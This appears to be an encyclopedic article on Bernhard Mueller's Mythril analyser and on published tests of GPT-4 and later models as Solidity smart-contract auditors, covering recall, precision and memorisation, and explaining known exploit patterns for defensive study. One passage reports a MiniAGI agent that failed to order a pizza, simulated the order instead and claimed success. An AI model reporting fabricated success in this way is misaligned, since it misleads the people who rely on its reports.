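# Bernhard Mueller and the use of GPT-4 to audit smart contracts

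## Who Bernhard Mueller is and what is known of his GPT-4 tests

Bernhard Mueller is a security researcher best known for Mythril, a tool that searches programs on the Ethereum blockchain for security bugs. More recently, he has built AI systems that look for such bugs by reading source code. He is also associated with posts on Medium from around 2023 in which he reportedly tested GPT-4 on code in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum programs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to predict text.

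The text, results and reception of those posts have not been established. The posts may still be real, since Medium authors can delete or retitle what they write, and many technical posts are never quoted or reviewed. But no list of bugs or success rate from 2023 can safely be attributed to Mueller without the post it came from. There is much better evidence on how GPT-4 performed when other people gave it the same kind of code, and on Mueller's own work before and after that year.

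### Smart contracts, audits and the cost of a bug

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. A lending contract, for instance, takes deposits, lends them out against collateral, and lets outsiders buy the collateral if its price falls too far, without anyone having to approve each step. Programmers usually write Ethereum contracts in Solidity, which a compiler turns into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network's computers execute. The compiled contract then goes live at a public address.

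Bugs in live contracts are expensive because anyone can call a contract's public functions and the code controls the money directly. An attacker does not have to break into anything first, and a successful attack sends the funds straight to the attacker's account, with no bank to reverse the payment. Often the project cannot patch the bug, because the code of a live contract cannot be changed unless the developers built in a way to upgrade it.

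The faults can be tiny. According to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, an attacker stole more than $120 million in November 2025 by exploiting an error in the direction of rounding to withdraw other users' funds. As a simplified example, suppose a pool holds 19 units of a token, divided into 10 shares, so that each share is worth 1.9 units. Solidity works in whole numbers, so the contract has to pay someone who cashes in one share either 1 unit or 2. Rounding down leaves the remainder with the other users, while rounding up gives the person leaving a tenth of a unit that belonged to the others. The loss is negligible unless an attacker finds a way to repeat the step many times, or to shrink the pool until a single unit is a large part of it.

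The program doesn't crash in such a case. Rounding up might even be correct elsewhere in the same contract, such as when calculating how much a borrower owes. Auditors call this a logic bug, meaning code that runs as written but doesn't do what the project intended. Someone reading the code has to know or guess that intention to find the bug.

An audit is a review of a contract's code for security bugs, usually before the contract goes into use. Some projects hire a firm, while others hold an audit contest, a public competition in which many auditors review the code and earn money for valid findings. *A Context-Driven Approach for Co-Auditing Smart Contracts* (2024), a paper on using GPT-4 as an auditor's assistant, describes manual auditing as comprehensive but slow and heavily dependent on the auditor's expertise.

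Mueller (2025) describes the job more fully in *Hound*, the paper on his later AI auditor. He says experienced reviewers scan the project quickly to identify its parts and see where the money flows, rather than reading every line from start to finish. They then guess what might be wrong and go back to the exact lines that would settle each guess, sometimes over days or weeks. He adds that the best contest auditors rely mainly on a code editor and careful reading, and that heavy analysis tools help only occasionally. He offers this as an intuition, without data, but it is notable because he wrote a heavy analysis tool himself. It also explains some of the appeal of a language model. If most of the work is reading, a machine that can read code and comments might take over a part of it that older tools could not.

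### False positives, precision and recall

The claim that a tool "finds bugs" leaves open how many bugs it missed and how many of its reports were wrong. Suppose a contract contains 10 real bugs and a tool reports 8 bugs, of which 4 are real. The other 4 are false positives. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, here 4 out of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of real bugs that the tool reports, here 4 out of 10, or 40%.

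It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. If the contract has 200 lines and each bug is on a separate line, a tool that flags every line reaches 100% recall with 5% precision. A tool that files only one report, which is correct, has perfect precision but finds a tenth of the bugs. Researchers therefore give both numbers or combine them into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The tool with 8 reports has an F1 of about 44%.

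How much each kind of error matters depends on who uses the tool. A missed bug can lose a project everything held in the contract, while a false positive wastes the time of whoever has to check the report against the code. At half an hour each, a hundred false reports take an auditor more than a working week, and the auditor may stop reading them well before the end. Mueller lists both errors among the obstacles to auditing with LLMs, and adds that models can make up facts about the code when they have little evidence.

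Recall is also hard to measure because nobody knows how many bugs a real contract contains. Testers can plant bugs in working code and count how many the tool finds, though planted bugs may be simpler and more alike than accidental ones. They can also check the tool's findings against an earlier human audit, but then a real bug that the humans missed is counted as a false positive.

An informal trial usually yields neither number. A tester who pastes one faulty contract into GPT-4 and asks what is wrong with it learns whether the model can find that bug, at least on that attempt, but not how often it would report a bug in sound code, because the trial included none. Blog posts from the first months of a new model tend to describe trials of this sort, and the same caution would apply to Mueller's 2023 posts if they were found.

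### Mueller's career and the 2020 to 2024 break

Most public information about Mueller's career comes from his own profile on Cantina, a marketplace for security reviews and audit contests. He describes himself as a "whitehat" since 1997, a hacker who reports flaws to the people responsible instead of exploiting them. He lists talks at security conferences including DEFCON and Hack in the Box, and a Pwnie Award for best research, which the security community gives out at the Black Hat conference.

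Early in 2017 Mueller created Mythril, an automatic analyser that uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete inputs and then solves for inputs that reach a bad state. Mythril reads compiled bytecode, whereas someone who pastes Solidity into GPT-4 gives it the source text, including the programmer's names and comments. Soon after starting Mythril, Mueller joined ConsenSys Diligence, the auditing arm of the Ethereum software company ConsenSys, as a smart contract auditor and software engineer. He had therefore worked on both automatic analysis and human review, the older methods against which people would later measure GPT-4.

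He retired from that job in 2020 for what the profile calls a four-year break. By 2025 he was active again as an independent researcher, and in May he came second out of 25 in a Cantina contest, winning about $20,000. In September he published the Hound paper. By October he had joined Sherlock, a company that sells smart contract security services, where he leads research on its AI auditor.

Mueller was working with GPT-4 in 2023, during his break from employment, so the break is no reason to doubt the Medium posts. On the code-sharing site GitHub, the account muellerberndt, which has the same name as his Cantina profile, hosts *MiniAGI*, a small autonomous agent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The program gives a language model an objective and lets it issue commands until it determines that the task is complete. AI Agent Store's *MiniAGI* listing also names Mueller as the author and dates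 the last recorded change to the code to June 2023. One of the sample runs analyses Bitcoin prices up to 19 April 2023, about five weeks after the release of GPT-4.

In another sample run, a security test, Mueller told the agent to find weaknesses in a computer on a local network, write a working exploit for each, leave a file on the machine as proof if it got in, and write a report of at least 500 words. The agent scanned the machine for open services and tried to use a known backdoor in an old file-transfer program. It then tried known flaws in two other services, at least one of them without success, before connecting to a port where a command shell was already available. It sent the command to create the file through that shell and declared the objective achieved.

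This is the closest Mueller's documented GPT-4 work from 2023 comes to an audit, but it still falls short of one. The vulnerabilities were old and publicly known, and the agent attacked most of them with ready-made exploits from Metasploit, a standard toolkit. Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, has the same set of vulnerabilities, so the target was probably a training system. Matching a known service to a known attack is a different task from reading an unfamiliar contract and noticing that it rounds in the wrong direction. None of the sample runs involves Solidity, and the runs do not show which of the two models was in use.

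A less serious run is more useful for understanding false positives. When asked to order a salami pizza, the agent tried an ordering service at a web address that did not exist. It then wrote and ran a function that only simulated placing the order, and reported that it had accomplished the objective. That report was worthless, and an LLM's claim to have found a critical bug deserves no weight either until someone reproduces the bug.

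### His own statement about early experiments

In an interview that Sherlock (2025) published on 9 October to introduce him as a new staff member, Mueller said he had been experimenting with AI auditing "since the early GPT-3 days". OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020, the year he left ConsenSys Diligence. If his recollection is right, the experiments began around the start of his break, nearly three years before GPT-4 came out.

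The statement makes it more likely that he tried GPT-4 on contracts in 2023. Someone who had been doing this since GPT-3, and was building agents on GPT-4 that spring, would probably have done so. But the statement doesn't include any contract, prompt, model version or number of bugs. It also leaves out whether the contracts in those experiments were older than the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text used to train it. If they were, the model may have been trained on a public explanation of a famous bug and simply repeated it.

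In the same sentence Mueller said that with the latest models he "finally" sees AI uncover interesting, complex bugs. The word suggests that earlier models, perhaps including GPT-4, had disappointed him. But one adverb is weak evidence and no substitute for a test result. It also appeared in a company's announcement of a new hire for a product it sells, where a contrast between old and new models is welcome.

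There is firmer evidence that he writes about AI auditing on Medium, but it comes from 2025. OffSeq's *Using AI Agents for Code Auditing*, an automatic copy of a Reddit post, dates from September of that year. The post advertises a Medium article under Mueller's account name that walks through an audit with Hound, from setup to a quick demonstration that one of the tool's findings was real. The audited code is a web server written in Rust, and the post does not mention GPT-4 or any earlier article. It does show that Medium is a natural place for Mueller to have published GPT-4 tests.

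A 2023 test of GPT-4 on Solidity would have raised questions that have to be answered from other people's work: which bugs the model caught and missed, how often it raised false alarms, and how it compared with symbolic execution and human auditors. Trail of Bits, a security firm, addressed the comparison with human auditors in *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023), published on 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. The firm had already spent four months trying to fit Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for code, into its Solidity audits.

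## Single trials and puzzles put to GPT-4 in 2023

On 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out, Conor Grogan, a director at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, posted on Twitter that he had "dumped a live Ethereum contract" into the model. He wrote that GPT-4 instantly pointed out several vulnerabilities and then verified a specific way to exploit the contract.

The crypto news site Unchained (2023) reported that the contract belonged to Proof of Weak Hands Coin, a token whose promoters called it a "self-sustaining ponzi scheme". It took in more than $1 million within three days of its launch in January 2018. Attackers then exploited a bug and took 866 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $800,000 at the time.

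Bowne (2018) reproduced the attack in a class exercise, *C 314*. The contract let one account move coins that belonged to another, and it treated coins sent to the contract itself as a sale. When it processed such a sale, it subtracted the coins from the account that gave the instruction instead of the account that owned them. If the account that gave the instruction was empty, selling one coin made the contract subtract 1 from 0. Balances could not be negative and the code did not check for this, so the result wrapped round to the largest number the variable could hold, giving the attacker a practically unlimited balance. Programmers call this an integer overflow (or, in this direction, an underflow), and version 0.8 of Solidity later prevented most such bugs.

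GPT-4 pointed to integer overflow too. But Sam Ragsdale, an investment engineer at the venture capital firm a16z, replied that the explanation probably came from a Medium post that a developer wrote at the time of the hack. Bowne's exercise had also been online since June 2018, more than three years before GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021. Nobody showed that the model was repeating either text, but the trial cannot rule it out. According to the Taiwanese news report *GPT-4除了聰明還能防駭客！* from 聯合新聞網, Grogan also tried the contract of Euler, a lending project, but it was too long for GPT-4 to process.

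The next day Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, described a similarly quick trial on a simple token's code. Singh (2023) quotes him in *ChatGPT-4 Can’t Handle Complex Smart Contracts, Says Blockchain Security Firm* as saying that GPT-4 would probably give correct advice on such code. Yu Xian thought it could not handle complex contracts, especially where the flaw depended on a larger context.

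### Bugs that span several functions

Trail of Bits had put far more work into its prompts. In its Toucan project, it first explained a concept such as ownership to Codex, with examples, and then asked a chain of questions. In one chain, it asked whether any function could change the contract's owner, then who could call that function, and then whether someone other than the owner could call it.

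Toucan worked on small examples but did worse on realistic ones. On seven programs of under 50 lines, it passed six ownership tests. On eight programs of more than 300 lines, it reported 15 possible changes of ownership, of which four were false, for a precision of 73%. It found the integer overflow in 10 of 11 small examples, but half of its 12 overflow reports on five larger contracts were wrong. Minor changes to the small ownership tests usually made the prompt fail. Trail of Bits warned that some of its test material may have been in Codex's training data, which would explain the good results on small cases.

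These counts are for Codex. The firm had only a few days with GPT-4, so it repeated some of the experiments by hand in ChatGPT and reported its conclusions without figures. It judged GPT-4 considerably better at Solidity than GPT-3.5, but still unable to reason about how functions affect one another, including in cross-function reentrancy.

Reentrancy is a bug that lets an outside contract call back into a contract before the first call has updated the contract's records. Suppose a bank contract's withdraw function pays out 10 ether and only afterwards sets the customer's balance to zero. If the customer is a contract, the payment can trigger its code, which can call the withdraw function again and collect another 10. The programmer can prevent this with a lock on the withdraw function. But if the bank also has an unlocked transfer function, the attacker can call that instead and move the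 10 ether still on record to a second account. The bank then sets the first balance to zero, but the second account still has 10 ether to withdraw. Each function looks reasonable alone, so the reader has to consider them together to find the bug.

The security firm Halborn ran into the same weakness in July 2023, when ChatGPT missed most of its examples of cross-function reentrancy.

Trail of Bits also found that GPT-4 did worse than the older Codex at identifying variables and arithmetic expressions, and at understanding integer overflow. The overflow result is odd because GPT-4 had just explained a famous overflow to Grogan. Memorisation would explain the difference, but the two trials used different code and prompts, and Halborn later reported that ChatGPT caught every overflow in its samples. Trail of Bits also used an internal test that it sometimes gave to job applicants, which was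 a better guard against memorisation. GPT-4 did better on it than Codex, but both failed.

### A missing check in a two-line function

GPT-4 could also miss a bug within one short function. Tong's *Can ChatGPT Audit Smart Contracts?*, written for the security firm Zellic, uses the example of a small vault contract. Users deposit tokens in the vault and receive credit tokens, which they can later exchange for their deposit. The withdrawal function has two lines. The first destroys the user's credit tokens, and the second then looks up which deposit those tokens stand for and pays it out.

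The user supplies the address of the credit token, and neither line checks that the vault issued it. An attacker can write a counterfeit credit token, create any number of units, and program it to name a valuable token that other people have deposited. The first line destroys the counterfeits, and the second sends the attacker the real deposits. Tong compares this to withdrawing money from the US Federal Reserve with forged dollars. The vault already keeps a list of the credit tokens it has issued, so checking the address against that list would fix the bug.

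Tong gave GPT-4 an introductory prompt and then the whole contract. GPT-4 missed the bug and confidently listed a different missing check of little importance. In a second run, it mentioned the right function but described a harmless or imaginary problem in it. Tong then pasted in one function at a time and told the model to treat attacker-controlled inputs as potentially malicious. This did not help, and GPT-4 missed the bug in all 10 tries across the series.

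Ten tries on one contract are weak evidence of how well a model finds bugs in general, and they don't rule out an occasional success on that contract. A model that found the bug in one try out of five on average would still miss it in all ten tries about 11% of the time. An auditor could in principle run such a model repeatedly, but would then have to check the false reports from every run.

Tong had also posted one of the popular tweets showing ChatGPT finding a smart contract bug, and now called those examples cherry-picked. People share striking successes and seldom mention failed attempts, so the posts from March 2023 are a poor guide to how often GPT-4 succeeded.

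### Puzzles from before and after the training cutoff

The security firm OpenZeppelin tested GPT-4 on more code, using its game Ethernaut, in which each level is a contract with a deliberate flaw for the player to exploit. Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at the firm pasted in the code for 28 levels, asked "Does the following smart contract contain a vulnerability?" and sometimes added follow-up questions. GPT-4 solved 19 of the 23 levels from before its training cutoff (83%) but only 1 of the 5 later ones (20%), which bears directly on whether it was relying on memorisation.

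Memorised solutions would produce such a gap. Players publish walkthroughs of Ethernaut levels, and GPT-4's training data probably included several for each of the older ones. A model trained to predict text learns to associate a contract with the explanation that usually follows it, and can then reproduce the explanation without working out what the code does. It can't do this for a level released after its training cutoff, so its score drops if its own analysis is weak.

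Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 20 solved levels had been scattered at random among the 28, the probability of one or none falling in the last five would have been about 1.5%. But five puzzles are too few to measure how well GPT-4 did on new code. One success in five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 72%. The model also gives different answers to the same prompt, so another run might have produced a different score.

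The later levels may also have been harder. In Halborn's trial, ChatGPT solved all the easiest Ethernaut levels but only 25% of those at difficulty level 4. But Halborn also found higher success on puzzles whose solutions were public before training. ChatGPT's overall success rate on Ethernaut was 55% in Halborn's trial and 71% in OpenZeppelin's, which shows how much the score on one game can vary with the prompts, the model version and the rules for counting a solution.

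GPT-4's one success after the cutoff is less impressive because its training data may have described the flaw behind the puzzle. OpenZeppelin lists the four later levels that GPT-4 failed, so the one it solved must be Motorbike. The firm created Motorbike after someone reported a real flaw in its code for upgradeable contracts and the firm published an advisory. In a forum post, *The Motorbike Level*, a player regretted having read the description of the flaw for work, because it gave away the puzzle. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4's training included a little text from after the cutoff, which could have included that description.

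Much stronger evidence of memorisation comes from ordinary programming. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on more than 8,000 problems from the competition site Codeforces. After controlling for difficulty, they found that GPT-4 was more likely to solve a problem that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problem dated from before the model's training cutoff in September 2021. Harder new problems could explain lower scores after the cutoff, but not why appearing on GitHub helped only with the old ones. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, GPT-4 solved none of the more than 70 problems from after the cutoff. The researchers could not rule out some other difference between old and new problems, and they did not test Solidity, but their results make memorisation a more plausible explanation for OpenZeppelin's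 gap.

The agent described in *SmartMemory* (2026) did not show such a gap. It looks for mismatches between contracts and the software outside the blockchain that communicates with them. Using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, it found 86% of 56 bugs disclosed before the model's cutoff and 88% of 25 disclosed afterwards.

Memorisation is still a problem for testers. OpenZeppelin (2026) raised it again about EVMBench, a set of 120 smart contract bugs that OpenAI released in February 2026. Most of the bugs came from public audits in 2024 and 2025, and the best models had training cutoffs as late as August 2025. By October 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the newest models' cutoffs had reached mid-2026, which left testers only a few months of new material. Testers can get round this by looking for bugs that nobody has reported. Anthropic ran its Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on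 2,849 recent contracts without known vulnerabilities, and both found two new ones.

### Leading questions and an invented bug

OpenZeppelin's score includes two levels that GPT-4 solved only with heavy guidance. On the Preservation level, the tester first asked the standard question, then requested an attack contract, and finally wrote, "Can you change the library address in the previous contract?" That question gives away most of the solution, and a tester has to know the bug to write it. Without those two levels, the score falls from 20 of 28 to 18 of 28, or 64%.

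Hints did not always work. In Gatekeeper II, the tester told GPT-4 that an attacker could pass the first two checks by calling from inside a constructor, the code that runs once when a contract is created, but GPT-4 still could not finish the attack. In Shop, where the aim is to buy an item for less than its price, GPT-4 kept answering that this was impossible, even after the tester asked for such an attack.

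GPT-4 made both kinds of error on PuzzleWallet, one of the later levels. It described a vulnerability that did not exist, and stated that an attacker could not become the wallet's owner. In *Ethernaut*, a walkthrough of the level, Tezcan shows how to do it in one call. The wallet has two contracts that share numbered storage slots. The first uses slot 0 for the proposed new administrator, while the second uses it for the owner. Anyone can propose an administrator, so an attacker who proposes their own address overwrites slot 0 and becomes the owner.

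The invented bug concerned multicall, a function that bundles several calls into one transaction. Multicall does have a real flaw: it allows only one deposit per bundle, but a second bundle placed inside the first is checked separately. An attacker can send 0.001 ether once, receive credit for it twice, and withdraw the wallet's own 0.001 ether as well. A hurried reader who knew multicall was flawed might have marked GPT-4's answer as correct. In Tong's second run, GPT-4 also identified the right function but not its actual bug.

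### How auditors received GPT-4

The firms broadly agreed that GPT-4 could help auditors but not replace them. Mariko Wakabayashi, who led machine learning at OpenZeppelin, said in Blockworks' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Shows Limited Success in ID’ing Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* that there was no "reliable reasoning" behind GPT-4's outputs and its weaknesses were too great for security work. She still encouraged colleagues to experiment with it on open-ended tasks. Tong expected language models to become a useful aid, and Trail of Bits thought the next generation of models might make capable assistants.

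These firms sell audits, so they had a commercial reason to conclude that customers still needed auditors. OpenZeppelin assured readers in its post that their jobs were safe. But the firms published enough detail for others to check some of the failures. Readers can confirm, for example, that Tong's vault accepts counterfeits and that an outsider can take over PuzzleWallet.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Immunefi, a platform through which projects pay outsiders for reporting bugs, received a flood of polished reports that made no sense. Some described functions that did not exist in the project's code. Immunefi began permanently banning accounts that submitted such reports. Its *ChatGPT Security Report* (2023) states that no ChatGPT-generated report had led to a real vulnerability. That is probably an overstatement, because Immunefi recognised these reports partly by their vague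 language and muddled logic, and might not have noticed if a researcher had found a real bug with ChatGPT and written it up carefully.

Security researchers surveyed by Immunefi were more favourable. About 76% had used ChatGPT for work such as auditing contracts, and 52% felt positive about it as a security tool, against 9% who felt negative. Yet 64% complained of its limited accuracy in finding vulnerabilities, and researchers most often chose education as the use it was best suited for. The survey did not separate GPT-4 from the weaker model in the free version of ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much GPT-4 had changed researchers' opinions.

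## Tests on labelled bugs and the comparison with symbolic execution

Most of the 2023 trials of GPT-4 covered too few contracts to measure precision or recall reliably. Other researchers tested models on larger sets of contracts with known bugs, and some ran older tools, including Mythril, on the same code. Mythril works very differently from GPT-4, which explains many of the differences in what the two can find.

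### How Mythril searches for bugs

Testing a function completely by running it would require trying every possible input. A single 256-bit integer, the standard number size on Ethereum, can take about 10^77 values. Symbolic execution avoids this by treating each input as an unknown, like x in algebra.

Mueller (2018), in *Smashing Ethereum Smart Contracts for Fun and Real Profit*, describes how Mythril performs symbolic execution. Wherever the code branches, Mythril follows each branch and records the condition an input must meet to get there. It combines the conditions along a path into one formula and passes it to Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. If Z3 finds an input that satisfies the formula, that input leads to the end of the path. If the conditions contradict each other, no input can follow that path.

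Mueller's first example is a function that stops with an error unless four times its input is less than 1,024. The solver returned 512, which triggers the error. A second function rejects inputs above 256 and then checks that four times the input is at most 1,024. Only an input above 256 could fail this check, and the function has already rejected those, so the error can never occur, which no feasible number of ordinary test runs could prove.

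Mythril also needs a definition of which outcomes are bad. Its detection modules provide this, each checking for a known kind of bug. One module detects withdrawals that anyone can make. After each outgoing call, it uses the solver to check whether an attacker could have sent the transaction and ended up with more ether than at the start.

Suppose a bank contract holds 100 ether that belongs to its customers. Its withdraw function takes an amount, sets the caller's recorded balance to zero and sends the caller that amount. The programmer forgot to check that the amount is no larger than the recorded balance. An attacker who has deposited nothing calls the function. The contract can't send more than it holds, so the amount must be at most 100, and the attacker profits only if it is above 0. The solver can return 1, which meets both conditions, and Mythril then reports the bug along with a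 transaction in which an account with a recorded balance of 0 withdraws 1 ether.

With the missing check added, the amount must also be at most 0, the attacker's recorded balance. No amount is both above 0 and at most 0, so Mythril stops reporting the withdrawal. Depositing 5 ether first doesn't help the attacker, because withdrawing the same 5 leaves them no richer.

The solved input makes Mythril's reports easy to check, but they can still be wrong. The 2018 version treated every stored value as unknown, so even in the corrected bank, the solver could have assumed that the attacker had a recorded balance of 50 ether that no transaction had created. Mueller expected extra false positives for this reason and wrote that someone had to verify the results by hand.

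Mythril also misses bugs, partly because the number of paths grows too quickly for it to explore them all. By default, Mythril considers two transactions in a row and limits loops to three passes, so it won't find an attack that needs three transactions unless the user raises the limit. *Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection in Low-Resource Smart Contracts Through Solidity-Only Training* (2026) used Mythril for comparison on contracts in Vyper, another Ethereum language, and reports that Mythril often failed to explore deep or complex behaviour.

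### Bugs that no pattern describes

Even an unlimited search would miss many logic bugs. Suppose a project promises a withdrawal fee of 0.3%, but the programmer typed 3%. A customer who withdraws 1,000 units pays 30 instead of 3, and the fee goes to the project's account. No outsider gains ether and nothing fails. Mythril has no pattern for a fee that is higher than promised, and the compiled code doesn't include the promised rate. Mythril can also flag a contract that works as intended. A faucet, which is meant to give ether to anyone who asks, fits the pattern of an unprotected withdrawal.

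The developer can state the missing intention by adding an assertion that the fee never exceeds 0.3%. Mythril's documentation lists a module for user-written assertions, and the solver would easily find an amount that violates this one. Weiss and Schütte (2019), in *Annotary*, had already extended Mythril for this purpose, because Mythril was not designed to check properties specified by the user.

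Mueller called defining such properties the "first and most important step" of formal verification. He demonstrated this step on a token adapted from an entry in a contest for harmless-looking code that conceals its purpose. The token had an owner, who could withdraw all the money, and a manager, who only maintained a list of bonus codes. Mueller wrote a short program to check that the owner could never change, and the solver found a way to change the owner. The manager could remove an item from the empty list, which made its length wrap round to the largest possible number. Every storage position then counted as part of the list, including the one that held the owner's address, so the manager could overwrite that address.

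An LLM might find the wrong fee without any assertion, for example by comparing the number in the code with a "0.3% fee" comment above the line. There is some evidence that this helps with real projects. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) cites LLM-SmartAudit, a system of several cooperating LLM agents, which found about 48% of the complex logic bugs in a large set of contracts from audit contests, while traditional tools found none.

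Symbolic execution solves for an input that triggers a bug, whereas an LLM describes the attack in prose, with no guarantee that it would work. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT's Smart Contract Auditing Capabilities Based on Chain of Thought*, Du and Tang (2024) gave GPT-4 a vault vulnerable to reentrancy and asked for a contract to attack it. GPT-4 explained the bug correctly but put the second withdrawal in a function that the vault never calls, so the attack failed. When Du and Tang told GPT-4 which bug to exploit, six of its ten attack contracts earned full marks for usability.

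Relying on names can also make a model look better than it is. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) tested 15 LLMs, not including GPT-4, on pairs of nearly identical contracts, one with a bug and one without. The file or function name often revealed the bug. When the researchers replaced such names, the models' balanced accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of buggy contracts that a model flags and the share of clean ones that it doesn't. The original names revealed more than ordinary comments would, so the drop doesn't show how much accurate names help an auditor.

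### GPT-4 and Claude on 52 attacked projects

In June 2023, David, Zhou and colleagues ran one of the first large tests, described in *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?* They collected 52 contracts from projects in decentralised finance (DeFi), which provides financial services through smart contracts. Attacks on these projects had caused losses of about $956 million. They tested GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer inputs, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They asked each model whether each contract had any of 38 types of vulnerability, taking one type at a time and requiring a yes or no answer.

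The contracts had 73 labelled vulnerabilities. GPT-4 found 32 of them (44%) and Claude found 26 (36%). David and colleagues describe the combined result as finding 58 of 146 vulnerabilities, or 40%, but the 146 counts each vulnerability twice, once for each model. Together the models gave 58 correct yes answers and 1,318 false positives, and only about 4% of either model's yes answers were correct.

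Random guessing did almost as well. Guessing yes half the time found about 37 of the vulnerabilities, more than either model, but produced 962 false positives, compared with 740 for GPT-4. GPT-4 flagged a vulnerability in 44% of cases where the contract had it and in 40% of cases where it was not among the labels. These two rates would be equal for a model that could not read the code.

The test was harsh in some ways. The prompt told the models to think step by step but answer with one word, so they could not work through the code in writing. Seven contracts were too long for GPT-4, so the researchers cut off the ends. Some of the false positives may have been real bugs that nobody had reported, though probably not hundreds of them.

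The models' training data might have included descriptions of the attacks, so David and colleagues also wrote five new contracts and inserted bugs into them. When each contract contained 15 bugs, GPT-4 found 59 of the 75, with 37 false positives. This true positive rate (another name for recall) of 78.7% is the paper's best-known result. When each contract contained only two bugs, GPT-4 found 2 of the 10, with 38 false positives.

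The second result is more relevant to an audit, because the attacked projects had between one and two labelled vulnerabilities each, far fewer than 15. A contract with 15 of the 38 types is also an easy test, since a random yes is right 39% of the time. GPT-4 still did much better than chance on those contracts, but on the ones with two bugs its yes answers were no better than guesses. Ten bugs are a small sample, and the one-word format may again have hurt GPT-4's performance. When the researchers let it write freely about the same contracts, it found 6 of the 10 bugs, though they did not count false positives in that version.

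The length of the code also mattered. GPT-4 found 12 of the 15 bugs in a contract that gives away tokens. When David and colleagues replaced the lines that import standard code with the imported code itself, which made the input about five times longer, GPT-4 found only 2. This was a single test, but real projects routinely import a lot of code.

GPT-4 did better on a recent attack when the researchers guided it. An attacker had taken about $1.1 million from a project called Level Finance by claiming the same rewards repeatedly, because the contract overwrote its record of past claims instead of adding to it. GPT-4 found the bug on the second query, after the researchers asked it to review functions individually. The attack was less than two months old, so memorisation is unlikely. But the researchers already knew the answer and could recognise it among any other suggestions from the model.

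### Mythril and GPT-4 on 732 planted bugs

David and colleagues compared the models with random guesses. Du and Tang, who work at the blockchain security firm Salus Security, compared GPT-4 with five existing tools, including Mythril. They used 35 contracts from a public benchmark, whose creators had inserted 732 bugs of seven types. They asked GPT-4 which types were present and on which lines.

GPT-4 had an overall precision of 96.6% and a recall of 37.8%. Du and Tang also report precision above 80% and a lowest recall of around 11%, but those figures are for individual bug types in the same set of 732. The table shows how many bugs GPT-4, Mythril and the best of the other four tools found.

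| Bug type | Planted | GPT-4 | Mythril | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow or underflow | 104 | 12 | 27 | 21 (SmartCheck) |
| Reentrancy | 104 | 47 | 29 | 104 (Slither) |
| Outcome depends on the order of transactions | 105 | 39 | not covered | 95 (Securify) |
| Reliance on the block's timestamp | 109 | 12 | 59 | 33 (SmartCheck) |
| Ether sent without a proper check | 100 | 11 | 90 | 90 (Securify) |
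| Failed calls ignored | 105 | 45 | 67 | 72 (Slither) |
| Authorisation through tx.origin | 105 | 105 | 95 | 105 (Slither) |

Mythril found 367 of the 627 bugs (59%) in the six types it covers, while GPT-4 found 232 (37%). GPT-4 was ahead only on reentrancy and tx.origin. In Solidity, tx.origin is the account that started a chain of calls. If a contract uses it to check for the owner, an attacker can pass the check by tricking the owner into calling a malicious contract, which then calls the real one. "tx.origin" appears in the source code, so a reader can spot this bug without working out what the program does. Overflow requires reasoning about numbers, and Trail of Bits had also found GPT-4 weak at it.

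The comparison favours the older tools in some respects. All seven types are standard patterns, and none is the kind of logic bug that tools such as Mythril can't describe. The table also leaves out false positives. The contracts averaged about 21 bugs each, so a model that listed only a few examples of a type would miss most of them. The benchmark dated from 2020, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training, but that should have raised its score.

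Du and Tang also tried GPT-4 on eight projects that human auditors had already reviewed. The auditors had reported 60 vulnerabilities, including errors in business logic and access control. GPT-4 found 8 of them (13%) and none in three of the projects. It was much better at describing what the projects did, with an average score of 6.5 out of 10.

### Why another test found the opposite

Other researchers found that GPT-4 often reported bugs that weren't there. Iuliano and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chen and colleagues on 142 vulnerable contracts, asking GPT-4 about nine types of bug at once. It had a recall of 90% and a precision of 24%, almost the same as in the original experiment. For the average type of bug, GPT-4 raised a false alarm on about a third of the contracts that didn't have that type.

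The results again varied by type of bug. GPT-4 caught 97% of the contracts with reentrancy, but also flagged 43% of those without it. It caught 98% of the contracts with flaws in access control, the rules on who may call which function, but wrongly flagged 67% of those without them. It did best on predictable random numbers, catching 95% with a false alarm rate of 7%. It caught only half of the front-running bugs, which let someone profit by getting a transaction in ahead of another person's.

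Much of the difference in recall probably comes from the scoring. Suppose a contract contains 21 overflows and GPT-4 points out three. Under Du and Tang's count, its recall is 14%. Iuliano and colleagues only asked whether each type of bug was present, so under their count the same answer scores 100%. The gap in precision is harder to explain, because both prompts asked about several types at once. The studies used different contracts and versions of GPT-4, and the labels may have been incomplete, so neither pattern is necessarily a fixed property of GPT-4.

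### GPT-5 as a verifier

Later models are much better at deciding whether a stated property holds. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025), in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 that reasons at length before answering. They wrote five kinds of contract, from a simple bank to a lending protocol, and made many versions of each with small changes, some of which introduced bugs. They also wrote properties in plain English, such as that the customers' total credit never exceeds the money in the bank. They tested the models on 667 of the 2,034 resulting combinations of contract and property.

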